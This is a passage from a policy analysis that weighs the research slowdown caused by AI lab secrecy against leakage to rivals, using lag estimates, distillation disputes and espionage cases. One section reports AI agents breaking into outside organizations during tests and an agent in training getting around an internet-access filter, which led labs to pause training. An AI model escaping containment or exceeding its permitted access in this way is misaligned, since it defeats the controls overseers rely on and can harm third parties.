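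| Effective labor lost | Slowdown with a constant power of 0.48 | Slowdown if labor and computing power are poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 16% | 20% |
| 50% | 28% | 37% |

Both columns count only the labor that secrecy wastes, but secrecy also wastes computing power when experiments wait for approval or teams duplicate training runs. If the constant-power formula attributes the rest of progress to computing power, losing 20% of labor and 10% of useful computing power would slow progress by about 15%, compared with 10% from the labor loss alone. Losing the same share of both would slow progress by that share.

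The conversion's most serious weakness is probably that it also treats researchers as interchangeable. The researchers who are hardest to replace are often those who notice that one team's result solves another team's problem. If a fifth of a lab's progress came from such connections and compartments prevented half of them, the lab would directly lose 10% of its progress, however much computing power it had. Excluding a few senior researchers could do similar damage while barely changing the total amount of labor. The formula also understates the slowdown in long chains of experiments, since the project with ten approvals lost 17% of its speed but hardly any labor.

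Two illustrative labs show how these losses add up. At the first, which has roughly level 3 security, researchers lose 5% of their time to procedures and spend 5% of what remains on work that another compartment has already done. The lab loses almost 10% of its effective labor, and its progress slows by just under 5%. At the second, which has roughly level 5 security, procedures and duplication each take 10%, another 15% of the staff are waiting for a clearance, and 20% of those who would otherwise be available can't get one. This lab loses about 45% of its effective labor, and its progress slows by about 25%, or 32% if labor and computing power are poor substitutes.

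These inputs are guesses, and someone who knows a particular lab well could easily choose others. But the comparison suggests clearances may account for much of the difference between moderate and extreme secrecy. Without the waiting and exclusions that clearances cause, the second lab would lose 19% of its labor and slow down by about 10%.

Under the long-run break-even rule, if secrecy stopped half the leakage, the first lab's slowdown would be worthwhile against a rival up to 90% as fast as the leader, but the second lab's only against one no more than half as fast. Level 5 security should stop more leakage than level 3, so the two labs wouldn't prevent the same share. But even if level 5 security stopped every leak, a 25% slowdown would be worthwhile in the long run only if the rival's own speed were below 75% of the leader's.

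### Published estimates and the 2026 pauses

The only published percentage discussed here is Aschenbrenner's illustrative 10%. It corresponds to a loss of about 20% of effective labor under the constant-power formula, which seems plausible for a lab with strict compartments and few staff it can't clear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the project behind the draft standard, lists keeping labs productive among the challenges of reaching SL5 but gives no figure for how much productivity they could lose.

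Some evidence from 2026 suggests that security concerns can stop some work altogether. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its models broke into three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

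OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access. This time the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

A lab that halted all research for two weeks would lose about 4% of a year's progress (own calculation). The August pauses covered only part of each company's research, and staff could work on other things, so they probably slowed progress less per week than a complete halt would. The pauses can't be used to estimate how much compartments or clearances would slow a lab, because the companies were trying to contain their models rather than hide ideas from rivals. They are evidence, though, that companies in a close commercial race will sometimes accept a visible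 delay for security, at least after something has gone wrong.

Containment and secrecy use some of the same tools, such as isolated networks and close monitoring of what leaves them. If better isolation had prevented these incidents, the companies might have avoided the pauses. A lab that isolates its systems early would then lose some speed every month but have fewer emergency stops, and only the net slowdown should count toward c. Nobody knows how much time this would save, and the saving wouldn't apply to measures such as separating research teams.

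### Proposals to lower the cost

The SL5 Task Force's main idea is to apply the strictest rules to a small area, the Weight Enclaves, which contain only the software they need. A wider network around them allows rapid prototyping. There, AI systems can write and run experiments that no person has fully reviewed, as long as these stay in confined environments with few privileges. A researcher testing a new training method on a small model could therefore avoid much of the delay of working in an enclave.

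But the wider network is still very restrictive. Thiergart and colleagues cut it off from all external networks and place every access point in a hardened zone with no wireless devices and normally no windows. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances can enter such a zone without a continuous escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. If one escort could supervise five researchers, a sixth of the people in the room would be escorts (own calculation). A lab could instead clear most of its researchers to the highest level, but it would then have to vet far more people in depth.

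The approach is also better suited to protecting weights than insights. A lab can keep the weights in an enclave because almost nobody needs to handle the file. But researchers in the wider network have to know the techniques they are working on, so the lab still needs to limit what they know. Thiergart and colleagues list research and software among the things to protect, and note that the building requirements depend partly on whether a lab also wants to prevent the theft of algorithms.

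Compartmentalization could also reduce the computing power available to train a model. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and any transfer too large for its deliberately slow outbound connection has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. For a lab whose chips are spread over several data centers, that limit could matter more than the hours its researchers lose to procedures.

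The task force proposes that companies vet their own employees to reduce delays. Employees would fill in a private version of the US government's background form, and those in sensitive roles would be interviewed. A lab could shorten the wait for new hires by giving them provisional access with extra safeguards while it checks them. It also wouldn't have to follow the government's rules on nationality. But a company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting would be good enough against the most capable states.

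In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo suggests that the government develop screening procedures that take hiring speed into account, and he cites the US nuclear industry as a legal precedent. He also wants faster government clearances for key industry staff, mainly so that officials can share classified warnings with them. Neither measure would help researchers whom the rules exclude because of their nationality.

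The task force and Nevo both recommend preparing early and activating the strictest rules only when they become necessary. The draft standard is meant to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and let them activate it within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the activation time at three to six months. Some of the preparation takes years, such as constructing shielded buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features, but most researchers could carry on as before while it happens. Nevo argues that creating the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. This is probably close to true if the government pays for the tools and buildings, and less so if a lab has to move its own engineers off research to prepare.

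Preparation mostly reduces the one-off delay, K. Once the rules are active, researchers still face the same approvals and limits on communication between teams every day. To reduce this continuing slowdown, a lab could apply the strictest rules to fewer people. If only a fifth of the second lab's research labor worked under its level 5 rules and the rest under the first lab's level 3 rules, the overall slowdown would fall from about 25% to about 8% (own calculation). The lab would have to know which insights need the extra protection, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that protecting a few "crown jewels" is always enough, because important insights spread easily. Restricting fewer people would also help less if they were the ones their colleagues most need to talk to.

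## How fast a rival would advance without leaks

A rival that stays four months behind the leader is moving as fast as the leader. Its speed comes from its own research, from public knowledge (papers, open models and whatever anyone can work out from a product on sale) and from leaks. Secrecy can reduce only the part that comes from leaks.

A rival's speed without leaks (r) includes progress from both its own research and public knowledge, so only leakage's share of its progress counts toward the break-even slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival gets 60% of its progress from its own research, 20% from public knowledge and 20% from leakage. Secrecy that stopped half the leakage would be worth a slowdown of up to 10%. Someone who counted public knowledge as leakage would put the break-even at 20% and might accept rules that shorten the lead.

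Nobody seems to have measured these shares for an AI lab. Several organizations have measured how far behind the rivals are, though.

### Measured lags

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

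Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so comparing open models with closed ones also compares the two countries, but only roughly.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older.

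CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier across five fields. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to one released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest estimate of the hacking lag, from October, which is six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

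| Comparison | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Chinese and US models, same index (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields (CAISI) | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and US models (CAISI) | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
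| Open and closed models, hacking (UK AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. Even in CAISI's results, it matched or beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on three mathematics tests and one science test. Most of the eight-month lag comes from three other benchmarks, which cover hacking, abstract puzzles and translating software between programming languages. CAISI or the benchmarks' makers keep the problems in the last two private, so developers can't easily train for them.

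*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that this is a general pattern, with public benchmarks understating the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that the companies hosting open models for private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, objects that CAISI and Epoch test models in a simple standard setup rather than in the coding tools the models learned to use.

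Scores also rise in jumps, as new models are released. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. In Epoch's index, it scores between GPT-5, which was eight months old by then, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old, so its lag could fairly be described as either eight months or five. All these comparisons leave out models that the leading labs haven't released, so the lead in research may be longer than the lead in products.

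Score differences are even harder to interpret. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year. But scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so a 3% gap could still represent many months of work.

The lags among American labs are almost too short to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of each other, and their scores on Epoch's index differ by 1.4 points. In Epoch's open-model comparison, eight points correspond to four to six months, so 1.4 points would correspond to a month at most (own calculation), and the uncertainty in each score is larger than that gap. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, scored about as well as Anthropic's February model. Because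 these labs are so close and all have large amounts of computing power, they probably have an r near 1 relative to each other.

### Two rivals with the same lag

A rival that lags by four months could be a strong one that gains little from leaks or a weak one that gains a lot. The rival in the earlier example, with an r of 0.8 and a leak rate of 5% a month, settles four months behind. A rival with an r of 0.4 and a leak rate of 15% a month also settles four months behind, since 0.6/0.15 is four. Even a precise measurement of the lag alone can't distinguish these rivals, but the break-even slowdown is three times as high for the weak one. The inputs in the table are illustrative, and the results are this report's own calculations.

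| | Strong rival, few leaks | Weak rival, many leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's speed without leaks (r) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Leak rate (λ) | 5% a month | 15% a month |
| Steady lead | 4 months | 4 months |
| Break-even slowdown if secrecy stops half of leakage | 10% | 30% |
| Time to catch a leader that stops | 4.5 months | 6.1 months |
| Lead six months after a breakthrough doubled it to 8 months | 7.0 months | 5.6 months |

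The events in the last two rows could distinguish the rivals. If the leader stopped, the weak rival would take longer to catch up because it would run out of things to copy. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, similarly distinguishes how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The published lags measure only the first. The second depends more directly on r but is a forecast.

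After a sudden breakthrough, by contrast, the weak rival recovers faster because the bigger gap gives it more to copy. Several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, which seems to be a case of fast recovery. But they could have learned a good deal from the product and OpenAI's announcement, so the speed of their recovery reflects both public knowledge and leaks.

A newer case is two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The test would require more accurate lag estimates than anyone has. The two rivals in the table differ by 1.4 months after half a year, which is less than the two-month difference between Epoch's looser and stricter methods.

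A rival's pattern of strengths may also help show whether it relied on copying a stronger model's answers. If it did, it should be weakest at whatever that model refuses to do for the public. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Moonshot's latest model fits this pattern. Moonshot released it in July, ten weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took the model's strong results on other benchmarks as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink.

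Kimi K3's hacking results were much weaker. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, but the public versions keep them on, so Moonshot couldn't easily have copied these abilities from the public versions.

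This is suggestive, but GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern in CAISI's tests, lagging less in hacking than it did overall. Long attacks are also hard for reasons unrelated to copying, and a company with less computing power might fall behind in them anyway.

### After the labs stopped publishing

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be "years ahead" by default. Until a couple of years earlier, researchers had published nearly everything, which helped other companies build good models. The leading labs had since stopped publishing their advances, so he predicted that a few of them would gain an advantage over everyone else equivalent to 10 or 100 times more computing power, unless their secrets leaked immediately.

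Two and a half years later, the lead is still measured in months. The average lag of open models has grown from three months to four, too little to call a divergence, and the British tests found a narrower gap in hacking. Aschenbrenner could attribute the lack of a large gap to leaks, because he thought failure to protect secrets was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. But someone who thinks Chinese labs are good at research would have expected the same lag.

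The end of publication still provides some evidence about how rivals keep up. Suppose two-thirds of what the weak rival in the table learned from the leader had come from papers, and the papers stopped. After two years, the lead would have grown from four months to nearly ten. For the strong rival, it would have grown to between six and seven months (own calculations). Epoch's figures for open models show neither increase. Either the leaders' papers mattered less than this, or the rivals made up for losing them by doing better research or finding other ways to learn from the leaders.

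Open models from Chinese companies are one replacement for leaks that an American lab can't control. After DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, several other Chinese companies released open models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A Chinese lab can study these models and the papers that describe them, so this part of r would stay the same even if OpenAI hid everything it knows.

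The short lags also limit the damage from a single leak. A lab that trails by six months can gain at most about six months from learning everything the leader knows today. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen insights could save an adversary years of work, and that may be true of a country starting far behind.

### Original methods and rediscovery

DeepSeek has published its own methods that researchers elsewhere take seriously. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs to read and write long texts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question, which removes the need for a second model to judge them. Epoch's essay cites both as evidence of good research taste and suggests that a shortage of chips may push labs like DeepSeek to try risky ideas that save computing power.

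It doesn't conclude that Chinese labs innovate faster than the leaders. Large language models based on the transformer, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. But MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to do so if they could get most of what they need by copying.

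Rivals also rediscover ideas once they know that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Some of the labs that followed OpenAI into reasoning models used several times less computing power in training. Rediscovery limits how much lead a leak can take away. If a rival would find a technique by itself after seven months, a leak after one month shortens the leader's exclusive use by six months, and a leak after six months shortens it by one.

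Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing power gives a rough idea of how much the leading labs know that others don't, which is difficult to observe directly. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate. A version of Qwen3 that Alibaba released a month earlier took about 4.8 × 10^24. Alibaba's model scores 145.8 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's scores 140.8, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. OpenAI therefore did no better with similar computing power, even though it had all its private methods available.

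One objection is that OpenAI had good reason to keep its best techniques out of a model that competitors could study. Another is that Alibaba may have trained more heavily for public benchmarks. Some techniques also help more as training runs get larger, in which case the leaders' advantage would appear only in their biggest models.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and nearly matched its score with about an eleventh of the training computation, though Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative. Algorithmic progress usually cuts the computation needed for a given score threefold a year. Over almost six months, that would account for a factor of about 1.7 and leave a factor of more than six unexplained (own calculation). Moonshot may have found better methods, learned from American models' answers or concentrated on what the benchmarks measure. None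 of these explanations fits well with American labs being years ahead in algorithms, unless learning from their models' answers accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Copying happens, but people who have studied it disagree about how much it contributes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner (2026), who leads a research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She warned against basing policy on the assumption that their advances come only from theft, and said that public information doesn't show how large a role distillation plays. Her position seems more plausible given the companies' original methods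 and spending on experiments, but r could still be quite low, because distillation is only one form of leakage.

### Computing power and export controls

Most Chinese labs have far less computing power than the leading labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI concludes in its essay that neither original research nor copied innovations can make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and that distillation probably makes the disadvantage "several times" smaller without eliminating it.

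How this affects r depends on whether a chip shortage slows a rival or only keeps it a fixed distance behind. Chips limit how many experiments a lab can run, which suggests that a shortage slows the rival. Under the constant-power formula used earlier for lost labor, a rival with equally good researchers but a tenth of the computing power would advance at about 30% of the leader's speed (own calculation). Public knowledge would raise the rival's speed somewhat. The break-even slowdown would then be high, perhaps 25% or 30% if secrecy stopped half the leakage.

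But chips also determine how large a model a lab can train, and there the rival may advance as fast as the leader while staying behind it. Suppose both companies have the same algorithms and their computing power grows equally fast. At the growth rates given earlier for algorithms and training computation, a tenfold shortage of computing power would keep the rival about ten months behind indefinitely, with an r of 1. If distillation cut the shortage to about a third of its size, the lag would fall to a little over five months (own calculations), which is close to what Epoch and the governments measure.

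In that case, secrecy could win back a few months once, but the lead wouldn't keep growing, while a slowdown would set the leader back further every month. If secrecy prevented half of distillation's effect, the leader would gain about two and a half months. That would offset a slowdown of about 10% over two years, but only about 5% over four. These figures assume that stopping distillation requires secrecy that slows research, which it may not.

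Both mechanisms are probably at work, and the roughly constant lag fits either. An r between 0.5 and 0.9 seems reasonable for the best Chinese labs, but this is a judgment, not an estimate from data. If secrecy stopped half the leakage, the break-even slowdown would be between 5% (at r = 0.9) and 25% (at r = 0.5). The illustrative lab with level 3 rules lost just under 5% of its speed, so it would still come out slightly ahead if r were 0.9. The lab with level 5 rules lost about 25%, so it would need r to be about 0.5 or its rules to stop much more than half the leakage.

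Export controls could make secrecy more worthwhile by lowering r. If tighter controls on chips reduced a rival's own speed from 80% to 70% of the leader's, the break-even slowdown would rise from 10% to 15%. According to Epoch's essay, the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centers and Chinese ones can't buy enough advanced chips. Zhipu's chief executive has said that the gap may be widening. Smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and, eventually, better Chinese chips would weaken the effect of the controls.

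The gap may be about to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, with Chinese labs under pressure from export controls, a chip industry that is still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. The first two would reduce r and the third would reduce leakage, so a longer lag alone wouldn't show which had fallen. If the strong rival in the table settled nine months behind because r had fallen to 0.55, the break-even slowdown would rise from 10% to 22.5%. If the cause were instead a drop in the leak rate from 5% to 2.2% a month, the break-even would stay at 10%.

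## What share of leakage secrecy can prevent

Most of the examples so far are based on the convenient assumption that secrecy stops half the leakage. The real share depends on how a rival gets a lab's ideas. Compartments prevent much of the leakage through gossip, for instance, but they don't stop a competitor from paying for the lab's product and training a model on its answers.

To calculate the preventable share, p, take each route's share of all leakage (s), multiply it by the fraction of that route the measures would block (b), and add up the results:

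p = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + …

If half of the leakage went through departing employees and half through distillation, and the measures blocked 60% of the employee leakage but none of the distillation, then p, the share of all leakage prevented, would be 30%.

What rivals learn from a lab's publications and products counts toward their speed without leaks (r), as before. It could reasonably be counted as leakage instead, and the break-even slowdown, p(1 − r), would be the same as long as p and r changed together. The earlier rival gets 20% of its progress from public knowledge and 20% from leakage, and secrecy can prevent half of that leakage. Its break-even is 10% whether public knowledge counts toward r (50% of 20%) or as leakage (25% of 40%).

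### RAND's 44 attack vectors

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 "attack vectors", or ways of getting at a lab's insights, in nine categories. Four categories cover breaking into software and accounts. The other five are attacks on or through AI systems, human intelligence (getting secrets through people), surveillance and network attacks, physical access, and attacks through suppliers. Most of the list comes from RAND's earlier work on model weights, but six vectors are new, mainly because people can pass on an insight in conversation.

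The experts judged which vectors would be feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 1 to 5. Human routes scored high for every class, including the amateur with $1,000. A few technical routes also did, such as misconfigured systems, which depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Workshop participants consistently considered human intelligence the most important threat.

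The number of vectors in a category doesn't measure how much leaks through it. Human intelligence accounts for only seven of the 44 vectors, while surveillance, network attacks and physical access account for 18 (own count). If a lab closed the 37 vectors that don't involve human intelligence, or 84% of the list, it might still prevent very little of the leakage.

An attack can be feasible but rare. An amateur may be able to get a researcher to say too much, but probably few amateurs try. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also deliberately didn't estimate how much damage the theft of any particular insight would do, so we can't derive the formula's shares from their scores.

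### Staff who leave and staff who talk

Toner told the senators that researchers often carry algorithmic secrets in their heads when they move to another company or country. Clearances do little to prevent this, since someone can pass every check, work honestly for three years and then accept a better offer. Compartments help more, because each person who leaves knows less.

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over this problem twice. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of roughly 20 early engineers on its Grok model, alleging that he copied confidential files before resigning to join OpenAI. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) describes xAI's claim that the material could save competitors billions of dollars and years of effort. That estimate comes from the plaintiff, and "years" is hard to reconcile with how close together the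 leading American labs are. But Li did have broad access to xAI's secrets, and it would have been hard to restrict what each engineer could see on such a small team without stopping people from doing their jobs.

xAI also sued OpenAI itself and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for it at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed the case for good. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI got Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Lin also held that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's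 *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. A lab can still sue a former employee who takes files, but it can't rely on the courts to keep a competitor from benefiting from what that person remembers.

Apple and OpenAI are also fighting over staff, though the alleged secrets concern consumer devices rather than AI research. Apple sued in July 2026, claiming that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI and that OpenAI encouraged departing staff to bring confidential material. OpenAI denies this (The Decoder's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly running a "coordinated campaign"*). In November OpenAI countersued over an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI, allegedly with knowledge of a new device and OpenAI's plans for later ones (The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*). If that is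 true, a lab would need to restrict what new employees see as well as what long-serving ones take with them.

Compartments probably work best against casual talk. RAND's experts worried about employees who accidentally give something away in conversation, at a conference or at a social event. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner claimed that a spy in 2024 could learn secrets simply by going to parties in San Francisco. Compartments help because employees can't reveal a training recipe they have never seen. Clearances help less, because an indiscreet researcher may have a clean record.

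### Spies and intruders

Clearances are meant to find people who might leak on purpose, but the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding suggests that they can easily miss one. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge also saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

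The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Google hired Ding in 2019. He began uploading its files in May 2022 and was reportedly discussing a job with a Chinese startup around June, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Continuous monitoring would have had a better chance of catching him, because he went on uploading for almost a year. Compartments might have limited what he took, but much of the stolen material was about the technology behind Google's AI supercomputers, which he worked on.

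It is hard to tell how much lead Google lost. Ding took more than 1,000 files on chips, networking and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Much of this would be of little use to a company without the hardware. In November 2023 his own startup, Zhisuan, was still circulating a document with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" about Google's computing platform, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. That would take an enormous amount of engineering. A company may lose less of its lead from the theft of thousands of pages than from the leak of one useful paragraph about how to train a model.

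Court cases are also a biased sample of leaks, because copying files leaves records that a company can find and a prosecutor can show to a jury, and memorizing a paragraph does not. The known cases therefore probably overstate how much leaks through copied files and understate how much leaks through memory and professional spies.

Toner's examples of computer intrusion include a 2023 attack on OpenAI, in which someone got into the company's internal communication channels and extracted information about how it develops its technology. Compartments could have limited the damage, because each team's channels would have held only that team's secrets. In another of her examples, hackers took four terabytes of data in April 2026 from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner thinks much of that data could be used to train advanced models. Compartments within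 a lab wouldn't have helped in this case, because they don't protect secrets held by its suppliers.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Dean considers a lab secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that level 4 security is meant to stop. If ten of these targeted the same lab and each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one succeeded (own calculation). Even RAND's definition of level 5 requires only that a lab could "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority state operations.

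### Distillation

Distillation requires no inside access, so compartments and clearances don't affect it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of around 670 exchanges per account (own calculation), which doesn't seem extraordinary for a busy customer.

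This may be why Toner expects stricter defenses to flag legitimate users too. A lab that blocks suspicious accounts, or keeps its best model off the market, mainly loses sales. Its researchers can work as fast as before, so the slowdown, c, shouldn't include those lost sales.

The US government and Toner disagree about how much distillation matters. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation. It called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and said that it considerably shortens development and lowers its cost.

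Toner testified in April that distillation probably wasn't the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She thinks several other factors, both legitimate and illegitimate, are at least as important. She also said that developers commonly use distillation to generate training data. This lets them speed up or skip some stages of development but can't give them a complete copy of the model.

The agencies may have intelligence that Toner doesn't, and they had five more months of evidence. But distillation could be central to a company's strategy without accounting for most of its progress. The quantities are also inconclusive. The agencies refer to billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while Toner describes training collections of several trillion words, but a strong model's worked answers to hard problems are probably far more useful per word than ordinary web text.

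Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents in November and found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. This fits Toner's view slightly better, although typical Chinese companies may not be a good guide to DeepSeek. When American officials complained in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

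Suppose secrecy blocks half of all leakage except distillation. If distillation accounts for 30% of leakage, secrecy prevents 35% of the total (p = 35%). If it accounts for 70%, p falls to 15%. Against a rival at 80% of the leader's speed, the break-even slowdown would be 7% in the first case and 3% in the second (own calculations). A lab that agrees with the agencies might therefore do better to monitor its customers than to compartmentalize its research.

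But this holds for a given r. If the extra distillation were in addition to all other leakage, the rival's speed without leaks would be lower, and the break-even wouldn't change.

### Products and publications

Rivals can learn from a product without training on its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its outputs, its response times and its published test results. Even knowing that something is possible helps a rival decide which line of research to fund. A lab could prevent this only by holding back the product, which rarely makes commercial sense.

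A lab has much more control over its publications, and it can stop publishing without slowing its researchers. But Toner warned against using trade secrets as an excuse to withhold safety information. She thinks safety test results, the goals a model was trained to pursue and the company's risk analysis overlap very little with what competitors want.

She also wants companies to disclose how far AI has automated their research, although Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings suggest that some of this information would help competitors.

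### An illustrative total

Nobody seems to have measured what share of leakage happens through each of these routes. The shares in the table are guesses for a Chinese rival, and so are the fractions that moderate and strict secrecy would block.

| Route | Share of leakage | Blocked by moderate secrecy | Blocked by strict secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who change employer | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Casual talk | 10% | 50% | 80% |
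| Spies and coerced insiders | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| Computer intrusion | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Distillation | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| **Preventable share (p)** | | **19%** | **41%** |

In this example, strict secrecy blocks most of the leakage through three of the five routes but less than half of the total. More than half comes through distillation, which secrecy does not reduce, and staff departures, which it reduces relatively little.

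With these values and the slowdowns estimated earlier, secrecy looks less favorable than it would if it stopped half the leakage. The illustrative lab with level 3 rules, which lost just under 5% of its speed, would benefit in the long run only if its rival moved at less than about 74% of the leader's speed, rather than 90%. For the lab with level 5 rules, which lost about 25%, the threshold falls from 50% to about 39% (own calculations). The best Chinese labs probably have an r between 0.5 and 0.9, so moderate secrecy would benefit the leader against some rivals in that range, but strict secrecy would not benefit it against any of them.

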